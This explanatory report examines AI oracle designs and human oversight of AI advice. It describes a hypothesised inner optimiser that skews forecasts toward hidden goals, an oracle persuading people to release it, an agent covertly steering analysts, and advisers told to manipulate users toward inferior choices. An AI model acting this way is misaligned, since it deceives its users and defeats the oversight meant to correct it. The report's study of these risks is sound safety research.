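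In the last step, ordinary computer code that auditors can read decides what to publish. For the bank, the network would estimate what follows each possible announcement, and the code would look for announcements that would come true if published. It would find three, putting the chance of failure at 15%, 50% and 85%, and would need a written rule for choosing between them, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. A *guardrail* then compares the odds of some specified harm if the answer is published with the odds if it isn't. With no announcement, the odds of failure are 1 to 4. Announcing 85% would multiply them by about 23, while announcing 15% would lower them, so any sensible limit would block the 85% announcement and allow the 15% one.

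### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if those estimates are too low in the wrong places. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount even with the guardrail in place. They prove that at every stage of training

$$P(\text{training has produced a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

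Both factors are defined by grouping all possible Predictors into narrow bands of training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the ideal posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. If one network in a billion is dangerous at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. If training makes them a billion times as common, the bound is 1 and doesn't limit the risk.

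After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. This bound is reassuring only if both factors are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one illustration, the guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 users, each with 100 safety-critical conversation turns. If 1% of Predictors misjudged any given turn, and the errors were independent, the fraction that misjudged all 10,000 turns would be $10^{-20000}$. The paper says that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

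The errors are probably not independent across turns. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge all 10,000 turns because of that one error, and the fraction of such networks could be closer to one in a hundred than to $10^{-20000}$. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous networks could be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. The fraction is also hard to measure, because training ends in the low-loss bands and a network with random settings almost never predicts well enough to fall into one. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous Predictors, which could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large but not prove that it is small.

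The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on consequence-invariance. Training contains no signal about what a Predictor's answers will cause, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, through something it does respond to, such as accuracy or consistency. The paper proposes checking whether quantities available to the training algorithm can predict which of several equally accurate networks are dangerous.

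A simpler result depends on neither argument. With enough computing power, the network approaches the ideal posterior, and the guardrail then works as well as it would with that posterior. This result doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$, but it doesn't cover a network that is still some way from the ideal. It also assumes that the ideal posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, which checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee. If each released answer may raise the odds of harm by 5% and the effects multiply, a hundred answers could raise them about 130-fold.

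### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

Training might favour dangerous Predictors, and not entirely by accident. Forecasting what people will do requires some representation of how they plan, and a network that contains machinery for planning might come to use it to pursue goals of its own. Such an *inner optimiser* could forecast accurately in almost every case and skew its answers only when that served its goals, which would raise training loss very little.

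Bengio and colleagues reply that errors must form a coordinated pattern across many safety questions whether they come from a hidden goal or from ordinary inaccuracy, and that the bound already includes every network with such a pattern. The design also requires training to give substantial weight to safety questions, which increases the penalty for errors on them. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a plan spread over many answers harder to carry out. This is a good answer if hidden planners are as rare as random coincidences. But if training on accuracy tends to produce planning machinery, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large even though the training signal never included the consequences of the Predictor's answers.

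The network might also represent something internally that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the task of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI has to put its intermediate hypotheses into ordinary sentences, estimate the probability of each, and use those estimates in the final answer. A made-up rationale would tend to produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. But this method extracts only knowledge that sentences can express, and the paper describes the problem as "not fully resolved". The method also depends on the network first learning to treat "X is true" as a question about the world rather than as something people say. The paper gives reasons to expect this and lists it among the things to test.

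### What the argument leaves out, and what exists so far

The safety argument concerns only misalignment that arises within a single Predictor. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use accurate forecasts to do harm. Bengio and colleagues also set aside the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, the interaction of several Predictors, and deliberate corruption of the training data. Someone must specify the harm in advance. The guardrail treats withholding an answer as the safe option, which would be a poor assumption for a flood warning.

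The paper states requirements for relabelling the data but gives no finished algorithm, and it does not test whether existing training methods would meet its accuracy assumptions. In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, to develop the design. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" at scale. In November, Be Giant's magazine feature *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. The evidence for all four designs therefore comes from proofs, small simulations and worked examples.

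### Reporting a range that nobody chose

When each of several predictions would come true if announced, Scientist AI uses a written rule to select among them. Under Heitzig's rule, the predictor reports a set of probabilities, so nobody has to decide which outcome is better.

Requiring only that a set contain the chance resulting from its own publication is too weak, because the set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% always qualifies and is useless. Requiring the smallest such set doesn't help either, since 15% alone and 85% alone both qualify, and Heitzig wants to avoid choosing between them.

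Heitzig's condition is stricter. A reader of the report may settle on any part of it and act on that part, or may ignore the report altogether. The report must contain exactly the probabilities that these reactions produce, with none missing and none left over. One can build such a report from nothing:

- If depositors hear no forecast, the bank fails with probability 20%, so 20% must be in the report.
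- Depositors who act on 20% bring the chance to 18%, so 18% must be in it too.
- Acting on 18% leads to 17%, then 16%, and so on towards 15%.

Each addition is forced, and once the process adds nothing more, the result is the *least fixed point*, which is the smallest report that reproduces itself. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that one exists. It requires only that a larger report never allows fewer reactions, which always holds because a larger report has more parts for readers to settle on.

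If the report must be an unbroken range, Heitzig proves that, under two conditions, it runs from the chance without a forecast to the forecast that repeated revision reaches, which would be 15% to 20% for the bank. The first condition is that the reaction to a single-number forecast has no jumps and never falls as the forecast rises, which is true of the bank's formula. The second is that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke. The bank's formula covers only single numbers, so it can't be used to check this. Depositors might take a range as a sign that the forecaster is not competent. If "15% to 20%" frightened them enough to raise the chance of failure to 25%, the report would be wrong, and the rule would produce a different range that included 25%.

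In Heitzig's example, the second condition fails. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% for a start-up's success would each come true, while without a forecast the start-up's chance is 40%. A vague answer unsettles the founder and moves the chance of success back towards 40%. If the report doesn't have to be an unbroken range, the smallest self-consistent report contains every value from 10% to about 26% and scattered separate points up to 40%, which would be hard to explain to an investor.

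The rule also depends heavily on the starting point, which is the bank's chance of failure without a forecast. If that chance were 49%, the report would be 15% to 49%. At 51%, it would be 51% to 85%. Heitzig defends this jump because it falls where the depositors' own behaviour changes from calm to panic. But a system that could no longer choose among answers might still choose the outcome by skewing its estimate of the starting point by two percentage points. As a safeguard, Heitzig would grade the network that makes the estimates only on accuracy, with no training signal from the rule's final report. This helps, but only the report that people actually see can be checked against an outcome. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to all the other reports as an open question.

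### Incentive, choice and influence

| Design | What it removes | What depositors would hear | Chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The incentive to affect readers | 20% | 18% |
| Zero-sum scoring | The incentive to affect the decision | Whatever the regulator chooses to announce | 15% if she insists on a forecast that comes true |
| Scientist AI | Any training signal from the effects of answers | 15%, if the release rule prefers less harm | 15% |
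| Set-valued oracle | The choice among self-consistent answers | 15% to 20% | Between 15% and 18%, if the range itself causes no alarm |

None of these designs would announce 85% for this bank, but they avoid it for different reasons. Zero-sum scoring gives the choice to the regulator, and Scientist AI gives it to whoever writes the release rule. With the other two, the answer depends on how the bank would have fared without a forecast, so a bank that was already more likely than not to fail would get a pessimistic forecast. A set-valued report could then help cause the panic, even though nobody selected it for that purpose.

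The designs could also work together. Heitzig suggests using the least fixed point as Scientist AI's release rule, although that system publishes one number and the rule produces a range. With a range, the guardrail could judge each release by the highest plausible estimate of harm.

All four still let the forecast influence depositors. Heitzig argues that they should, because people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. A second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, tries to limit influence by restricting answers to a short list that people have judged safe. This would probably stop an oracle from persuading people to release it, but would do much less to protect the bank. If depositors took "it will survive" to mean a 15% risk and "it will fail" to mean 85%, a list with only those two answers would be enough to cause a run.

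## Do people who keep the final say still decide?

Whichever design a developer picks, someone must still read the system's answer and decide what to do. That step protects people only if the reader would sometimes decide against the system. Aghion and Tirole's busy manager could veto any proposal, but it was rational for her to approve most of them without studying them. In experiments, many analysts, consumers and reviewers behave similarly. But many people in courts and hospitals ignore computer recommendations.

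A high rate of agreement with a system's advice can't show who decided, since careful doctors and tired ones may approve it equally often. To measure deference, a researcher has to find out what people would have done if the system had advised the opposite.

### A coin flip for every choice

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial with 50 professionals who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Each spent about an hour analysing a set of farm data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Two of the three researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

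The client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4% before extending the service. To reach a recommendation, each analyst faced four questions of method that a competent person could answer either way.

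| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Close the service | Extend it to all farms |

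Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it also had instructions not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four questions of method, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time by chance. Analysts picked a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points. The gap would be the same if the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% themselves, agreeing with it by chance on half of those.

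When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched in 60% of cases. They switched in only about 7% of cases when it agreed with them, so very few were changing their minds unprompted. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, although a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate one.

The trial has several weaknesses. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The agent was also instructed to take a side, which an ordinary assistant may do less firmly.

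An analyst who deferred to the agent on any one of the four choices lost little, because both options were defensible. She might, for example, have had no strong view on whether to count large farms more heavily. A sceptic could argue that the analysts therefore lost nothing by deferring on all four. This is less convincing, because the four choices together largely determined what the analysts told the cooperative to do.

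### How the method decided the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence over the recommendation itself. Its randomly assigned preference for a policy raised the chance that an analyst would recommend that policy by 17 points (p = 0.069), which by a rough calculation is compatible with any effect from zero to about 35 points. The agent also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence for that was weaker still (p = 0.110).

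In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each recommendation from only the four coin flips about method. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Help with the details may therefore have influenced the experts' conclusions, even though the figures above, taken alone, suggest that experts kept the conclusion for themselves.

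For example, suppose that farms using the service grow 5% more per hectare but also spend more, so their yield per unit of cost rises by only 2%. An analyst who measures yield per hectare finds a gain above the board's threshold and recommends extending the service, while one who measures yield per unit of cost finds a gain below the threshold and recommends closing it. Neither analyst needs advice about what to recommend, and either could reject the agent's opinion on that question and still be under the agent's influence.

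The AI users also did more competent work. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 65 minutes with AI, compared with 90 without. People weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so some of the difference may come from who was in them, but a gap that large probably means the AI helped. A cooperative that hired one of the AI users would quite likely have received a cleaner report, but a coin flip would have decided many of its assumptions. A reviewer looking for mistakes would not have flagged those assumptions, because none of them was a mistake.

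### Being persuaded, going along and not noticing

When an expert follows an agent, she may have weighed its argument and been persuaded that its option is better. Or she may have gone along with it, accepting the option without forming any view of whether it is better. In either case, she may not notice that the agent affected her choice.

Some evidence suggests that the agent persuaded participants. When explaining their choices later, 77% of them repeated at least one of its arguments, occasionally almost word for word. Those who abandoned a position they had already stated must also have had an opinion to begin with. But repeating an argument is weak evidence that it convinced someone, because a person who accepted an option without thinking and then had to justify it would probably repeat one too.

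The evidence that many analysts went along with the agent is at least as good. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. On 77%, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In this trial, most analysts probably had no opinion yet for the agent's proposal to shift. The agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently, and the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

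Only 15% of the participants mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that somebody had set the agent's preferences. Those who followed the agent on every decision were just as confident as the rest. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, so forgetfulness doesn't explain these results.

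The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many failed to notice. An analyst asked why she used yield per hectare will naturally talk about farms, not about who first suggested the measure, and a professional may be reluctant to credit her software. The ownership ratings are harder to explain this way. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

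People are no better at noticing influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the altered prices swayed them as much as undergraduates. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

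These differences matter to anyone relying on an expert as a check. An analyst who was persuaded has reasons for her view, so a colleague with better reasons can change her mind. If she only went along, she has no view to defend, and the next adviser could probably lead her the other way just as easily. The economic model of persuasion, with its ceiling of 60 approvals in 100, applies only to the persuaded analyst, because it assumes a listener who weighs every report. If people don't notice the influence, an auditor who interviews them will underestimate it, even when they answer honestly.

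### Preferences that nobody assigned

Ordinary users work with an agent whose opinions come from its training rather than a coin flip, and those opinions may vary much less. Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the same task 123 times with an unmodified agent and no human analyst. In 91% of the runs, the agent made the same five choices.

As a rough guide, if analysts followed this agent as often as they followed the one in the trial, and their four choices of method were independent, about half of them ($0.91 \times 0.86^4 \approx 0.50$) would choose the same four methods. If each analyst had tossed a coin for each choice, about 6% would have chosen that set. Real experts don't choose at random, and an unmodified agent may argue less firmly, so the true difference is surely smaller. But a cooperative that commissioned three analyses to be safe could easily receive the same analysis three times.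 The researchers warn that many teams using the same model might produce a false consensus.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) provides some evidence that users' opinions have little effect on their agents' conclusions. It builds on an earlier project in which many teams of social scientists analysed the same data about immigration. Researchers with anti-immigration attitudes had tended to produce estimates that favoured their views. When the experimenters wrote such an attitude into the instructions of two coding agents, the agents' estimates hardly changed. One agent's average went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

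This is partly good news, because the agents resisted a bias that human researchers did not. It also means that a user who states her opinions may still get the same default method as everybody else. The hidden instructions in the farming trial did influence the agent, but they named the exact option it should favour. A developer or employer who writes an agent's instructions can do that, but a user who hasn't thought about the question can't.

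### Advisers with a hidden aim

Neither option in the farming trial was wrong. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested deliberately bad advice in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 2026). They gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best in the circumstances. The participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

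Some participants had a neutral adviser. Others had one that was told it would earn 100 points if the participant came to prefer a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third group had an adviser with the same aim and a set of established manipulation tactics. Although they could only talk, the last two advisers were clearly agents in this report's sense.

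According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the experiment, the misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The share of people who preferred an inferior option rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

| Adviser | Called it helpful, financial | Called it helpful, emotional |
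|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and manipulation tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

In the emotional scenarios, people rated the adviser with a hidden aim almost exactly as helpful as the neutral one, so a company would not have detected the hidden aim by tracking user satisfaction.

Adding the manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect, and may have made the advisers easier to spot. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that about 13% of people in the financial scenarios noticed signs of influence with the plain misaligned adviser, compared with 29% with the one that used tactics. The groups were small enough that this difference could be chance. If the difference is real, ordinary-sounding advice would be a better way for a system to influence people.

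Sabour and colleagues measured preferences in hypothetical situations, so the participants' choices had no real financial or social consequences. Their advisers also had the participants' personality profiles, which a hospital's forecasting model would not have for its doctors. And people choosing a fitness tracker had little reason to suspect manipulation. The persuasion model suggests that suspicion helps a great deal, but the experiment had no group that was warned.

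### Does it help if the system explains itself?

Regulators and designers often hope that people will catch more errors if a system gives its reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In their study, 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations and made about 3,000 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

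Evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely than those working alone to decide as the AI recommended, and the effect was strongest when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions, judged against in-depth expert evaluations, whether they saw the AI's rationales or only its verdict. Those who saw rationales followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. Their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the verdict, and they may have rejected more of the promising ideas.

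The evaluators were screening quickly, which probably matters. A careful reader can check a rationale, but a hurried one is more likely to take it as evidence that somebody has already checked.

Expertise seems to help when people use it to examine the work closely. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study of 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output carefully. They finished less of the test as a result, so an employer who counted only completed tasks would have rated them lower.

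Delegation can also erode the skill a person would need to disagree later. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 software developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who used the AI for explanations instead of delegating the work to it. This conflicts less with the innovation study than it first appears to, because the developers asked for explanations to understand something, while the evaluators were given them for a decision they were trying to get through.

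### People who ask to be told

In all these experiments, researchers chose the task and supplied the adviser. Anthropic studied what people do on their own, using about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It used an automated classifier, checked against human labels, to find conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

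Severe cases, in which the person's independent judgement seemed fundamentally compromised, were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were far more common, with each type appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

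The company found little sign of Claude pushing people in a direction of its own. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Some sent messages to partners or relatives exactly as Claude had drafted them, then wrote back to say they regretted it. In the report's terms, these people handed over real authority that Claude had not sought.

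In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received higher approval than average. Approval was below average when people appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message the AI had drafted. But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably, as one would expect if they hadn't found out they were wrong.

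Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, and a change in who leaves ratings could explain the increase. The analysis covers consumer conversations, so it provides little evidence about how people use AI in their jobs. It also relies on automated judgements about rather subjective matters and mostly measures the potential for harm.

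There is only limited evidence about work. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on an analysis of about 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. People can delegate a task and still make the decisions. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, people mostly chose what to build and the agent chose how to build it. This is a sensible division of labour for much software, but in the farming trial, the choice of how to measure productivity largely determined what the cooperative should do.

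### Judges and doctors who ignore the number

The best evidence that people resist machines comes from older and simpler systems. Many American courts give judges a score that predicts how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, which judges may follow or ignore.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which had made such scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. The requirement changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia. Judges there gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but they appeared to use the scores less over time. The study found no robust evidence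 that reoffending fell.

Some of the Virginia judges' overrides involved young defendants, who tend to get high scores because young people reoffend more. Judges often treated them leniently anyway, following a long tradition of holding the young less to blame. They could do this without doubting the forecast, because they cared about blame, which it did not measure. A person with the final say is supposed to be able to act on such concerns.

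These comparisons rely on changes in policy over time, but *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a randomised trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw risk assessments in a randomly chosen set of cases and not in the others. Seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Doctors can be even harder to persuade. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. This was often reasonable, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but a doctor who has learned to dismiss alerts may also dismiss an important one.

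Laboratory studies have also found resistance. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

The studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why the judges disregarded a score while the analysts followed their agent, but a few differences seem important. A risk score is one number beside a case file that the judge knows how to read. It comes with no argument and does none of her work. The coding agent wrote the analysis, so an analyst who rejected its choice of method would have had to ask for the work again or redo it herself. Judges also have firm views about what a sentence is for, while the analysts had never thought about this cooperative before.

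If these explanations are right, a bare forecast leaves people more room to decide than a system that talks and does the work. That would support the older hope for predictors, at least for those that output a number and stop. It would be less reassuring about a general-purpose model that answers a request for a forecast with three fluent paragraphs of reasoning.

### When is overriding an improvement?

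A judge who overrides a score exercises real authority, but she may make a worse decision. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and she overrides it in 20. Each override corrects an error if the system was wrong and creates one if it was right. If she picks the 20 cases with no insight into where the system fails, she will correct about 4 errors and create about 16, and the number of correct decisions will fall from 80 to about 68. To improve on the system, she must pick cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, even though it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

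Few judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to dramatic recent events.

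Radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) also gave a good forecast too little weight relative to their own reading. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AI predicted more accurately than almost two thirds of the participants. Yet giving radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

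Other readers of medical images have the opposite problem. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. With the software, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting the difficult cancers. The 2013 analysis by Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues found that the other 44 became slightly better at detecting the easier ones. A hospital that looked only at average performance might adopt the software and never learn that it was missing some cancers that only its best readers used to find.

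Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, but hurt when the AI was better, because people overrode it at the wrong times.

"People should defer less" is poor general advice. If a system is more accurate than its users and has no aims of its own, a user who follows it will usually do better than one who second-guesses it. But a user in the habit of deferring won't automatically stop when the system is wrong, or when its instructions reward it for a bad result. Human oversight is meant to catch those cases, and a person who defers because the system is usually right gives little protection in them.

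### From an hour's exercise to a public institution

None of these researchers secretly placed a biased adviser in a finance ministry or a military headquarters, and an ethics board would presumably block such an experiment. Applying their results to such places requires a lot of guesswork, and the errors could go in either direction.

An official deciding on a flood barrier has weeks rather than an hour. She knows the town, has colleagues who may disagree with her, and faces contractors and residents with reasons to attack a bad forecast. This should make her harder to steer than an analyst who first learned of the farming cooperative that morning. Courts provide for such opposition by letting a defence lawyer challenge a risk score in front of the judge.

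Responsibility may have the opposite effect. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score and he commits a violent crime, there will be a record that she ignored a warning, but if she detains a defendant who would have been harmless, nobody will know. So following the score is safer for her career, whatever she thinks of it. Participants in a laboratory study have no career at stake, so such studies can't measure how strong this motive is.

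Important decisions may also be one of a kind. A judge handles hundreds of bail cases and could in principle learn where a score goes wrong, at least for the defendants she releases. A government deciding on a bank rescue during a panic gets no such practice. Its position is more like that of the analysts, who saw each question once and never found out whether they had chosen well.

The person with formal authority is also often several steps away from the AI. In the farming trial, the final say belonged to the cooperative's board, which would have received a report from a qualified analyst. Most of the analysts did not mention the agent when they explained their choices. A board member could scrutinise the report, disagree with the AI on principle and refuse to consult one herself, and still be choosing between options that a coin toss had determined. The board was fictional, so nobody knows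 how often real directors would have asked who chose the measure of productivity.

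## Do laws on automated decisions cover systems that only advise?

Legislators who want to protect people from automated decisions have to define when a decision is automated. This is easy when a computer stops a payment and nobody looks at the file. It is harder when a computer estimates a probability and an official acts on it, because the official has formal authority over the decision but may have little real authority. Some rules now in force in Europe, Britain and the United States depend on how the official works, while others depend on what the system is for.

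### One risk score in two offices

Suppose an agency that pays housing benefit uses a model to estimate the probability that a household no longer qualifies. When the estimate is above 80%, an official reviews the case and decides whether to stop the payments. Last year, each of the agency's two offices reviewed 500 such cases and stopped payments in 485, or 97%.

In the northern office, a review takes about four minutes. The official sees the score and the household's file and is free to reject the score, but she has not been trained in how the model works or where it tends to fail. She records her reasons only when she disagrees with the score. In the southern office, a review takes an hour. The official there has had this training, phones the household, checks its income and writes down the reasons for every decision.

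The model is a predictor, and in both offices it works by predictive influence, since a person chooses whether to stop the payments. If identical agencies existed in the EU, the UK and the US, the main rules would probably apply to them as follows:

| Rule | What the answer depends on | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person is meaningfully involved | Probably applies | Probably doesn't |
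| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The same, taking account of reliance on profiling | Probably applies | Probably doesn't |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | What the system is for, and whether it profiles people | Will apply from December 2027 or later | The same |
| US memo M-25-21 | Whether the output is "a principal basis" for the decision | Probably applies | Arguable |
| UK *Tameside* duty | Whether a public authority informed itself adequately | Applies, and the agency may be in breach | Applies, and is easier to meet |

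### What "solely" means in Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when an organisation may make a decision about someone "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour.

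Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. Calculating the housing score is therefore profiling, and stopping a benefit has a legal effect. The remaining question is whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing.

In guidelines adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading, which would let any agency avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "approve". The guidelines require meaningful human involvement, and Rijo explains that a decision still falls under the article if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The northern officials rejected 15 scores out of 500, so they aren't quite rubber-stamping. But an official who has four minutes and doesn't know where the model fails can hardly assess its estimate, so a regulator would probably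 treat her decisions as automated.

### The credit score that was a decision

The leading case on systems that only make predictions is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, who had a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

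The court did not accept this, and held that the score could itself be an automated decision. According to the ruling's operative part, as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons, this is so when a third party "draws strongly" on the probability to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Otherwise, applicants would have had trouble getting an explanation from anyone, because the credit agency could have replied that it decided nothing, and the lender would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

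The SCHUFA ruling undermines the defence that a system only predicts. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in local government, notes that profiling is, strictly speaking, the stage before a decision. Since the ruling, profiling can itself count as the decision if the stage after it adds little.

How little it must add is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the court relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The housing agency's 97% looks similar, but both offices have that figure, so a court would also have to look at how their officials reach decisions.

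The ruling also differs from the housing agency's case because it concerns a company that sends scores to somebody else, and decisions about contracts rather than benefits. A court could fairly easily extend the reasoning to the agency if it bought its scores from a contractor. But if the agency built the model itself, there would be no third party, and the case would depend on whether the official's involvement was meaningful.

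The agency may still be able to use the score if Article 22 applies. Organisations may make solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that under SCHUFA, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so the agency needs one of these grounds even if nobody complains. It probably also owes the household an explanation. In February 2025 the same court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that one claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer.

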